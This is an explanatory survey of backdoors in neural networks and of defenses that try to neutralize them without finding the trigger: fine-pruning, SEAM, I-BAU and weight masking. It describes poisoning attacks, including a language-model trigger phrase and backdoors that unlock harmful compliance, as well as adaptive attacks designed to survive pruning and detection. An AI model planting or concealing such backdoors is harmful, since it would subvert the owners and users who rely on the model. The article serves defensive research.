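# Neutralizing possible backdoors in neural networks without detecting them

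## Backdoors and two ways to argue that a model is safe from them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. Those numbers are hard to interpret, so an owner mostly judges a network by testing it on new inputs. Such tests can miss a backdoor, which is a behavior that someone has planted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker knows. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), similarly defines backdoor attacks on classifiers as attacks that make the model mislabel inputs containing a particular pattern.

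An owner who suspects that a model has a backdoor can search for it, or can treat the model in a way that should disable any backdoor, without ever learning whether there was one. The second approach is called neutralization. It is hard to know whether the treatment worked when nobody has found a backdoor to check it against.

### Sunglasses and a two-word phrase

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face recognizer. To about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, they added 57 pictures of faces with the same purple sunglasses pasted on, each labelled with the name of one chosen person. After ordinary training, the network gave that person's name to more than 90% of the faces wearing the sunglasses. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) rebuilt the attack. In their illustration, the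 network identifies Mark Wahlberg in the sunglasses as A.J. Cook but still identifies people without the sunglasses correctly.

A backdoor in a language model works the same way, with words in place of the sunglasses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, for example, the model should answer Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the reply to agree with the user. The resulting model answers Lima to the plain question and Quito when the phrase comes first.

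A trigger can be a fixed string or a style of writing, and the planted behavior can be almost anything. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for testing defenses against backdoors in language models, includes one backdoor triggered by the single token "pls" and another triggered by prompts rephrased in Gen-Z slang. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

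### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input with correct answer y, t(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and y* for the attacker's chosen answer. Then

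clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(t(x)) = y*]

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are measured on different inputs, so a model can score high on both. The face recognizer that Liu and colleagues trained had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an attack success rate of 100%.

Their test set held 12,830 photographs, ten of each of 1,283 people. At 97.8% accuracy, the network gets about 282 of them wrong, as would a network without a backdoor that had the same accuracy. If one test photograph happened to show the sunglasses that trigger the backdoor, it would add a single error to the 282. Accuracy would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone to investigate.

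A larger test helps little if the trigger is rare. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary inputs, a tester who tries 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of missing it. Guessing something close to the trigger may not help either. Chen and colleagues used a pair of glasses as a trigger and built their attack so that a different pair would not set it off. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoors with phrases that resembled the trigger and found that the backdoors remained specific to the trigger itself.

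### The attacker who supplies data and the attacker who supplies the model

Chen and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who can slip a few samples into the training data but knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data. An honest party then trains the network. Language models get much of their training text from the public web, and this attacker needs only a few documents to backdoor them. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the gibberish backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

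The other attacker trains the model and delivers it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm returns an accurate classifier, but a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. The firm then sells applicants the secret change. Liu and colleagues let this attacker use any number of poisoned examples, choose any training settings and even set weights by hand. The only restriction is that the attacker does not have the private examples the customer will use to check the model.

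Defending against an attacker who runs the training is much harder than defending against one who only contributes data and depends on the result of honest training. An attacker who runs the training can try the expected defense on the model before delivery and keep adjusting the model until the backdoor survives. An attacker who knows the defense and designs the backdoor to survive it is called an adaptive attacker. A data poisoner can also be adaptive, but has fewer things to adjust.

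### Absence and neutralization as claims

The owner of a suspect model might hope to establish either of two statements:

- Absence: "this model contains no backdoor."
- Neutralization: "any backdoor this model contains no longer works."

To claim that a model has no backdoor is to claim that no possible trigger works. An owner who wants to make this claim has to search for triggers, and a thousand failed guesses barely support it, though a single working trigger would refute it. Even short phrases are too numerous to test. Khilar's trigger is four tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10^18 sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about 185,000 years, and a list of short phrases would still leave out a trigger such as Gen-Z slang.

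Real searches are more sophisticated than that, but their results are mixed. Khilar reports that methods that use the model's gradients to search for a suspicious input reached a recall of about 0.16 in one public competition, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. A more recent method identified 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. That is a strong result for a detector, but an owner who declared a model free of backdoors whenever the method found none would have been wrong about the other five.

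Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those from before fine-tuning, without running the model, and picks out the token for which the change is most unusual. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then acted as the attacker and added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. With this penalty, the method recovered none of the triggers at any strength tried, while the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. These trials covered only two models per setting, but they show how easily a trainer who knows the search can defeat it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search.

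Those authors therefore called for ways to neutralize backdoors without detecting them. A treatment must still work against every trigger the attacker might have chosen, so neutralization is logically no easier than detection. But the owner no longer has to find the trigger in a particular model, and researchers can study the treatment in advance on models in which they planted the backdoors and know the triggers.

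The owner of a suspect model can measure clean accuracy before and after the treatment but cannot measure attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with their defense, which deletes neurons one after another. Attack success collapses once enough neurons are gone, but a defender who doesn't know the backdoor cannot tell when this has happened. The owner's grounds for believing that any backdoor has been neutralized must therefore come from results on other models or from a mathematical argument that applies to this one.

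### Washing hands without looking for germs

Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 proof, compared removing a backdoor without finding it to using hand sanitizer, because people clean their hands without knowing whether they are dirty (Quanta Magazine, *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, 2023). *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) credits the analogy to him and explains that nobody can see the pathogens on a hand, but washing eliminates any that are present and does no damage if there are none, so there is no need to check first.

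The analogy has two premises, and a treatment for neural networks has to satisfy both. The first is that washing works on every germ. For a model, this means that the treatment must reduce the attack success rate to a harmless level for every backdoor the attacker could have planted, including those designed to survive the treatment. The analogy understates how hard this is, because nobody designs germs to survive a particular soap.

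The other premise is that the treatment does no harm, meaning that the model's clean accuracy stays about the same. Without this premise the task would be trivial. A program that picks one of the 1,283 names at random would respond to the sunglasses with the attacker's chosen name less than 0.1% of the time, but it would be useless for recognizing faces. Smaller losses matter too, because an owner who treats every model without checking also lowers the accuracy of the clean ones. In practice the two premises are hard to satisfy together, because a harsher treatment is more likely to break an unknown backdoor but also more likely to break the model.

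### Removal, suppression and blocking

Saying that a backdoor "no longer works" can mean different things. Removal erases the backdoor's mechanism from the weights. Suppression leaves the mechanism in the weights but stops the known trigger from working. A defender can also leave the model unchanged and block the trigger by rewriting each image or text before the model receives it. *SemPurify* (2026) does this for image models and belongs to a family of defenses called purification. Blocking protects only the inputs that pass through the filter, so a copy of the model running without the filter still has a working backdoor.

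A backdoor's attack success rate can be near zero because the backdoor has been removed or because it has only been suppressed. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their backdoored models on clean text, the language-switching trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a pace that varied with how the poisoned samples had been mixed into training. We can't determine from this decline alone whether clean training was removing the backdoor or suppressing it. The difference matters once someone trains the model further or the attacker varies the trigger.

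Inspecting the weights does not easily show whether a model has a backdoor either. Khilar took the weights where the trigger had left its clearest trace and restored them all to their values before fine-tuning. The attack success rate stayed at 97%, so the backdoor's mechanism was in other weights or had copies there.

### Defenses that estimate the trigger and defenses that do not

Many defenses begin by reconstructing the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. For each class, the defender computes the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the defender treats that change as the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains how the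 defender then repairs the model. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to 20% of a set of clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on the full set so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

The repair then depends on how accurately the trigger is reconstructed. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the reconstructed trigger often differs from the original, which then still works at a considerable rate after the repair. The computation required also grows with the number of classes, so the face recognizer would need 1,283 separate reconstructions, and a language model has no short list of classes to go through.

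A blind defense applies the same treatment to every model, without estimating the trigger or the target behavior. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes such techniques as minimizing the effect of any backdoors that may be present, but says they often reduce performance. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) argues that they cannot deter attackers, because they never expose a malicious supplier, and favors detection followed by removal. That objection is fair for a customer who wants to hold a supplier to account, but it has no bearing on whether the treated model is safe to use.

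Some authors use "blind" more loosely. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) calls its method blind because it needs no knowledge of the network, the trigger pattern or whether a given image is an attack, but the method still estimates where in each image a trigger might be.

Even a strictly blind defense relies on assumptions about backdoors in general, and an attacker can deliberately violate them. For example, the pruning defense of Liu and colleagues assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

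## Fine-pruning: removing inactive neurons, then retraining

When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg began their work in 2018, researchers already had some evidence about where in a network a backdoor sits. Gu and colleagues, whose 2017 BadNets attack made a traffic-sign detector misclassify signs with a Post-it note on them, had observed that images with the trigger activated neurons that were inactive on ordinary images. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the sunglasses backdoor and in a speech recognizer. Their explanation was that a network has more neurons than its task needs, and training on poisoned data teaches some of the unused ones to recognize the trigger. If they are right, an owner can disable a backdoor by deleting neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

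### Deleting neurons from the least active upward

A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise:

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the neuron's input, w its weights, b a constant known as the bias, and a the neuron's activation. A neuron is dormant on an input if a = 0. The owner needs a set of clean examples and proceeds as follows:

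1. Run the clean examples through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until clean accuracy has fallen past a preset threshold.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because deletions there affect the network's behavior most. In convolutional layers, which extract features from the input, a "neuron" means a whole filter that detects one feature anywhere in the image.

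In experiments, pruning went through three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that the task needs, clean accuracy fell, and the procedure stopped. The owner cannot observe the second phase, but pruning until clean accuracy falls completes it, provided that the phases come in this order.

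Liu and colleagues tested pruning on the face recognizer, on a spoken-digit recognizer backdoored to report the next digit up when the audio contains a particular noise pattern, and on a reproduction of the Post-it attack on traffic signs. In all three networks, attack success dropped sharply once they had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. When they stopped pruning at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

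### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues also designed an attack in which an attacker who controls training prunes the network before adding the backdoor. The attacker first trains a clean network and deletes its dormant neurons, as the defender would. Next, the attacker trains the smaller network on poisoned data, restoring a neuron whenever the network has too little capacity to learn both the task and the backdoor. The customer expects a network of the original size, so the attacker finally puts the deleted neurons back with lower biases. In the formula above, a lower b keeps the sum below zero, so the restored neurons stay dormant.

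These restored neurons are decoys that pruning deletes first, while the backdoor remains in the neurons that process clean inputs. In the face recognizer, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. Pruning did not lower attack success there until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For speech, lowering attack success to the earlier 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high even as pruning damaged the network.

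A neuron's activation can take any value from zero upward, so the same neuron can serve both normal behavior and a backdoor that depends on how strongly the neuron fires. A backdoor can also work by suppressing neurons that a clean input would activate. The early attacks relied on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, but backdoors in general don't need such neurons.

### Why fine-tuning fails alone

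The other obvious treatment is to fine-tune the network on clean data to try to remove its response to the trigger. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the speech network, which uses the AlexNet design, within an hour, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days. But fine-tuning on clean data does little to change the inactive neurons that pruning removes.

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error L changes with that weight. For one clean example, the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights is

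∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The gradients of a neuron's outgoing weights are proportional to its activation a, so they are also zero when the neuron is dormant. A backdoor neuron that stays dormant on every clean example gets no correction, and one that is nearly dormant gets very little. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on these neurons, so training to improve it leaves them as they are.

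The pruning-aware attack lacks this protection from fine-tuning. Its backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning on clean inputs changes their weights. In fine-pruning, the owner first prunes the network, which targets backdoors in neurons that clean inputs don't activate. The owner then fine-tunes what is left, which targets backdoors like the pruning-aware one and also recovers accuracy lost to pruning. The table gives attack success rates, where "ordinary" refers to the original attacks.

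| Task | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and it raised the traffic-sign network's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3% under the ordinary attack. The remaining attack success rates for traffic signs, 28.8% and 36.6%, are less serious than they look, because that attack had no particular target and any wrong answer on a sign with a Post-it note counts as a success.

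Dormant neurons can explain why fine-tuning barely affected the ordinary traffic-sign attack, but not why it cut the ordinary face attack's success rate to 0%. The face attack used dormant neurons, so it should have survived. Perhaps fine-tuning changed earlier layers and so altered the signals reaching the backdoor neurons, but the experiments don't settle this. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, and for faces they do. For speech, though, the attack's success rate was 52% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning, which is puzzling because pruning should have removed only decoys.

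### The defender's choice as a game

If fine-tuning already handles the pruning-aware attack in some tasks, an owner might skip the pruning. Liu and colleagues answer this with a small game between defender and attacker. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker's is the negative of that. For ordinary speech attacks and fine-tuning, for example, it is 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555. The full table for speech is:

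| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning is the defender's better choice because it gives higher utility against both attacks. An attacker who expects fine-pruning should use the ordinary attack, which gives the defender the lower utility of the two, 0.968. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone.

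Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. In their speech results, however, the pruning-aware attack is worse for the defender, who scores 0.468 against it and 0.555 against the ordinary attack. The advice is right for traffic signs, where the same calculation gives −0.064 for the ordinary attack and 0.453 for the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning is still better for the defender than fine-tuning in both tasks, and for faces the two defenses' scores differ by at most 0.001.

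The game includes only two attacks, but an attacker who runs the training can invent a third, which adds a column. The defender's guaranteed utility is the lowest number in the fine-pruning row, so a new column could lower it, and there is no way to tell from the first two by how much. The scoring also treats one point of clean accuracy as worth one point of attack success, which an owner who fears a single disastrous input may well reject.

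### The attacker chooses the starting weights

Liu and colleagues themselves noted that a third attack would need a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from the delivered weights, which the attacker chose. It reduces the error on clean data until it reaches a minimum, a set of weights from which no small change lowers the error further. If a minimum near the delivered weights still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning can settle there, because the clean error is the same whether or not a trigger works. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker could find such weights.

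This also limits the gradient argument. A shared neuron gets a gradient from clean data, so its weights can change, but those changes won't necessarily weaken the backdoor. If the network already does well on clean examples, the gradient may be small, and the changes may leave the response to the trigger intact.

Their proposed remedy was to add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With no noise, this is plain fine-pruning, but with enough noise, the delivered weights no longer matter and the owner is in effect training a new network from random initial weights. This removes the backdoor, assuming the owner's data are clean, but it also removes everything useful the network learned from the supplier's training. The owner hired a supplier because training from scratch was too expensive. The owner may also have far less data than the supplier, so a network trained from scratch on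 the owner's data could be much less accurate.

A useful amount of noise, if one exists, would be large enough to push the network away from every nearby minimum with a backdoor, but small enough for a short fine-tuning run to restore its accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not determine this amount. An owner can't find it by trying increasing amounts on a suspect model, because the owner can see whether clean accuracy recovers but not whether the backdoor is gone. An adaptive attacker could also add noise during training and keep the backdoor only if it survives. Later retraining methods try other compromises, such as re-initializing only the final classifier before fine-tuning.

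### Fine-pruning against newer backdoors

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that fine-pruning was the third most popular baseline. Only about 58% of the proposed defenses considered an adaptive attacker, so papers that report beating fine-pruning have often compared the two methods only on attacks that weren't designed to survive either.

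Fine-pruning still works against the kind of backdoor it was built for. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested it on image classifiers with a BadNets backdoor, which is triggered by a small fixed patch in the picture. They counted a backdoor as cleared if attack success ended at 5% or less. In the standard implementation, fine-pruning cleared all 11 independently trained networks. They then tried four other attacks, including one that blends a faint pattern into the image, against three defenses: fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a variant of fine-tuning that uses a second network as a teacher. The three defenses together cleared 1 of 69 cases, 23 per defense, so fine-pruning succeeded at most once in 23 attempts.

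Even with the BadNets patch, the outcome depended on how the attacker had trained the network. On networks that Xu and colleagues trained themselves, pruning the last convolutional layer and then fine-tuning cleared none of 88 cases, even though they tried deleting from 10% to 95% of the filters. They then retrained the backdoored networks with the settings of the standard implementation, using 100 passes through the data instead of 40 and a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller. The same defense reduced attack success on these networks to 2%. When they changed only the learning rate, attack success after the defense was 11.9%, and they could not identify the cause. None of these networks came from an adaptive attacker, but an attacker who supplies the model can choose the training settings.

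Pruning across many layers was more reliable on the same networks. Deleting 10% of the filters cleared 3 of 8 backdoors, and deleting 20% or more cleared all 8. With a clean set 1% the size of the training set, many-layer fine-pruning cleared 9 of 10 networks, while fine-tuning alone at a moderate learning rate cleared none. With a clean set as large as the training set, fine-tuning alone cleared all 10. Pruning is therefore most useful when the owner has little clean data, which is usually the case.

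That owner also loses the most accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied the same treatment to networks without a backdoor and found that it reduced clean accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and 0.28 points with all of it. Public rankings of defenses measure this loss only on backdoored networks, where there may appear to be none, although Abad and colleagues had also tested defenses on networks without a backdoor and found that many lowered accuracy. In the standard BadNets test, fine-pruning raised accuracy by 0.22 points on backdoored networks but lowered it by 1.05 points on networks with almost no poisoned data. The second figure matters more when owners treat every model without checking for a backdoor.

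### Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary work

Many newer attacks, like the pruning-aware attack, place the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use, but they do so without decoy neurons. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors for several target classes at once, each with one or more triggers that work independently. Their triggers are real images from the target class, hidden invisibly in other images, so they contain features that the network already uses. They found that with five target classes and one trigger for each, pruning lowered clean accuracy before attack success, and they report similar resistance with ten triggers per class.

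*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attacks spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, using poisoned examples with correct labels. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped four points lowered attack success by at most 28 points, and in three cases not at all. The proposed reason is that an attacker who cannot change labels must rely on neurons that clean examples already use. The attack in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) varies its trigger from image to image, and its success rate stayed near 100% until pruning had removed almost all of the layer's 512 filters. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports a similar result for a backdoor that the attacker can later withdraw. Clean accuracy and attack success both stay high as pruning proceeds, then collapse together.

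All four results come from pruning without the fine-tuning that should follow, so they mainly confirm that pruning alone is not enough. *Temporal Poisoning* predicts that fine-tuning would restore accuracy and leave the backdoor in place. That is possible, but the experiments did not test it, and the prediction conflicts with Liu and colleagues' result that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor from shared neurons.

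Tests on other kinds of model give mixed results. *CatBack* (2025) attacks two models that classify rows of tabular data. Both are transformers, a type of network now common in language models. Pruning up to 90% of the neurons in their feed-forward layers and then fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one of them on small two-class datasets. The same treatment failed to remove it on a large dataset, and on a dataset with more classes it both failed and reduced clean accuracy. On the other transformer, accuracy recovered but attack success remained high.

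For text, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares pruning methods on a sentence sentiment classifier. After fine-tuning alone, a trigger based on writing style still flipped the label in 35.4% of cases. One pruning method reduced this to 29.5%, about the same as fine-tuning alone at a higher learning rate (28.2%).

Object detectors, which must locate things in an image as well as name them, are even harder to clean by pruning. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), no pruning level between 10% and 90% gave a usable result. In three detectors, attack success fell below 50% only when pruning had also ruined their performance on ordinary images. One group of attacks became steadily more successful as pruning increased. Attackers can also build backdoors that only pruning activates.

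The complete procedure fails most clearly against a backdoor that the attacker wrote into the weights without any training data. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) does this in an image transformer by editing a few weights to act as a logic gate for the trigger. Pruning deleted 644 neurons, 3.49% of those eligible, before clean accuracy had dropped by the permitted margin, to 74.36%. None of these deletions broke the gate, because its neurons are not consistently inactive on clean images. Fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy to 79.55%, slightly above its level before pruning, while attack success remained between 92.5% and 100%. Liu and colleagues had warned that, from starting weights like these, training on clean data recovers accuracy but keeps the backdoor.

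## Stronger retraining without knowing the trigger

Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place because it changes a well-trained network very little. Later methods try to change the network more, for example by training it on false labels or on clean images with a simulated trigger added. None of them needs the real trigger, though several compute a substitute for it.

### Forgetting everything, then relearning the main task

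A network that learns a new task often loses an old one abruptly, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually try to prevent it, but Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, cause it on purpose and then restore only the main task. Their method, SEAM, has two stages:

1. Forgetting. Give every image in a small clean set a random wrong label and train the network on them, drawing new wrong labels for each pass. With ten classes, stop once accuracy on these images is below 20%.
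2. Recovery. Train on other clean images with correct labels until accuracy is back to 97% of its original value.

To explain why false labels help, Zhu and colleagues approximate the network by a linear model around its current weights. Training on images X with labels y then changes the output for any input x by

Δf(x) = K(x, X) [K(X, X) + cI]⁻¹ (y − f(X))

Here K measures how much two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, c is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The last factor is the gap between the labels and the network's current outputs. In ordinary fine-tuning this gap is close to zero, so almost nothing changes. Wrong labels make the gap as large as possible, which also changes the outputs for triggered images, provided those images depend on the same weights in the same way as the clean ones, as measured by K.

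The forgetting stage damages both tasks about equally. In a test on one network, attack success fell only slightly faster than accuracy as the share of wrong labels grew, and both ended near zero. Recovery then separates the two tasks, because the recovery images teach the main task again and none of them links the trigger to the attacker's label. Zhu and colleagues also argue that triggered images overlap little with the recovery images, so recovery barely changes the network's scrambled outputs for them. But if the overlap were very small, the false labels would not have disturbed the backdoor during forgetting. The theory gives good reason to expect a forgotten backdoor to stay forgotten during recovery, but weaker reason to expect the forgetting stage to work on every backdoor.

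In experiments it usually did. Zhu and colleagues tested 24 networks that classify digits, traffic signs or small photographs, using 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. Attack success fell from over 99% to at most 3.7%, and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, training from scratch on 10% of the training images reached only 71.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for SEAM. SEAM therefore keeps much of what the supplier's training achieved, which was hard to do when adding random noise to the weights.

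It can do so because false labels mostly change the layers near the output, while the early layers that extract features change little. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe SEAM as disabling a backdoor rather than erasing all traces of it, and warn that further training on poisoned data could revive it.

SEAM was also tested on networks from TrojAI, a public backdoor competition, using clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set for both stages together. The test's score subtracts attack success from accuracy after the defense and divides the result by accuracy before it. In one round, SEAM scored 90% in 39 seconds per network, while fine-pruning scored 71% in 35 minutes. The score does not show how much of the missing 10% is lost accuracy and how much is surviving attack success.

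SEAM is a strictly blind defense that assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like, but it does assume that the backdoor shares weights with the main task. Zhu and colleagues accept that an attacker could defeat it by putting the two tasks in separate parts of the network, though the unusual design might expose the attacker. An attack that makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network still succeeded about 22% of the time after SEAM. Triggers that ordinary training had created by accident still worked 43% to 60% of the time.

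### Training against the worst trigger

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, instead train the network to resist a simulated trigger. Let θ be the network's weights, L its error on one example, and δ a change to the image of size at most C. With n clean images x_i and correct labels y_i, the objective is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

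The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the single δ that causes the most error when added to all the clean images. The outer step then changes the weights so that the network gives those altered images their correct labels. The same δ must work on every image, as a trigger does, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate change for each image. The inner step doesn't aim for any particular wrong class, because the owner does not know the attacker's target. This lets the method handle backdoors with several targets.

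Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results. Over 20 runs, attack success fell slowly and by very different amounts. One reason is that the worst δ changes whenever the weights change, and simple alternation ignores this. The proposed algorithm, I-BAU, therefore uses the full gradient

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

where the second term estimates how δ would respond to a change in the weights. That term would vanish if the inner step always found an exact maximum, but in practice it does not.

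An owner can measure this objective, unlike attack success, without knowing the trigger. If the worst-case error is close to zero, no fixed change of size up to C fools the network on the clean images. But the search might miss the worst δ, so a low measured error does not prove this. The objective also leaves out triggers larger than C and triggers that change each image differently, such as by warping it. I-BAU may still remove such a backdoor, but the objective does not guarantee it.

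### Finding sensitive neurons and weights

Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, perturbs the network instead of the images. For a neuron with inputs z, weights w and bias b, it changes the output to

a = σ((1 + u) w·z + (1 + v) b), with u and v between −ε and ε

where σ is the neuron's activation function. The method chooses u and v for all neurons together so as to cause the most error on clean images. In a backdoored network, this tends to push clean images into the attacker's target class, which suggests that the neurons responsible belong to the backdoor. The method then learns which neurons to keep and which to delete by balancing ordinary error against error under the worst perturbation.

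This procedure is blind and assumes nothing about the trigger's appearance. It does assume that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive, and it needs enough clean data to identify them. Chai and Chen, in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found that with ten clean images the perturbed network no longer favored the target class. Deleting whole neurons also seriously damaged small networks. With 50 clean images, one such network's accuracy fell from 86% to 50%.

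The owner must also decide how many neurons to delete. The implementation in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, bases this number on attack success on the test set, which an owner cannot do. When Xu and colleagues replaced this method with a rule that an owner could follow, the accuracy lost on networks without a backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points.

Chai and Chen's own method, adversarial weight masking, gives every weight a multiplier m between 0 and 1 instead of deleting whole neurons. It also computes a simulated trigger Δ, as I-BAU does:

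min over m of αL(f(x; m⊙θ), y) + β max over ‖Δ‖₁ ≤ τ of L(f(x + Δ; m⊙θ), y) + γ‖m‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means each weight is multiplied by its own m. The first term protects accuracy on clean images, the second weakens the response to the simulated trigger, and the third pushes multipliers toward zero so that the network drops weights it doesn't need. The limit τ applies to the total change over all pixels, so a small patch fits within it more easily than a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

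Chai and Chen compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch as the trigger. Before any defense, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time. About 10% is normal for a network without a backdoor, since it assigns roughly a tenth of the images to the target class.

| Clean images | Adversarial neuron pruning | I-BAU | Adversarial weight masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.18% | 11.26% | 10.46% |
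| 500 | 11.15% | 35.61% | 12.11% |
| 200 | 11.53% | 83.89% | 10.90% |
| 100 | 11.42% | 97.82% | 11.10% |
| 50 | 11.21% | 98.92% | 11.42% |

Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU remains effective with 100 clean images, but it had no effect with that number in Chai and Chen's tests. Chai and Chen were promoting a competing method and may have used different settings, so their result doesn't establish how much data I-BAU needs in general. Still, an owner with 100 images should not rely on the original claim.

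Weight masking also has limits. With 50 clean images, accuracy in the same test fell from 87.8% to 80.5%. A nearly invisible trigger still succeeded 26% of the time on this type of network and 45% on a smaller one.

### Finding the target class first

I-BAU and weight masking search for a simulated trigger among possible changes to the image. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) instead examine the numbers inside the network that the last layer uses to choose a class. A trigger changes these numbers, and the method tries to reconstruct that change from clean images alone.

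For each class k, it computes the smallest shift s_k that would move every clean image into that class:

minimize ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(s_k + z_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here z_i is the list of numbers for image i, and w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Standard software can solve this problem exactly. A backdoor makes its target class easy to reach, so the shift for that class should be unusually small. If a class's shift is far enough below the average, the method treats that class as the target. It then fine-tunes the network to give clean images their correct labels even with the shift added.

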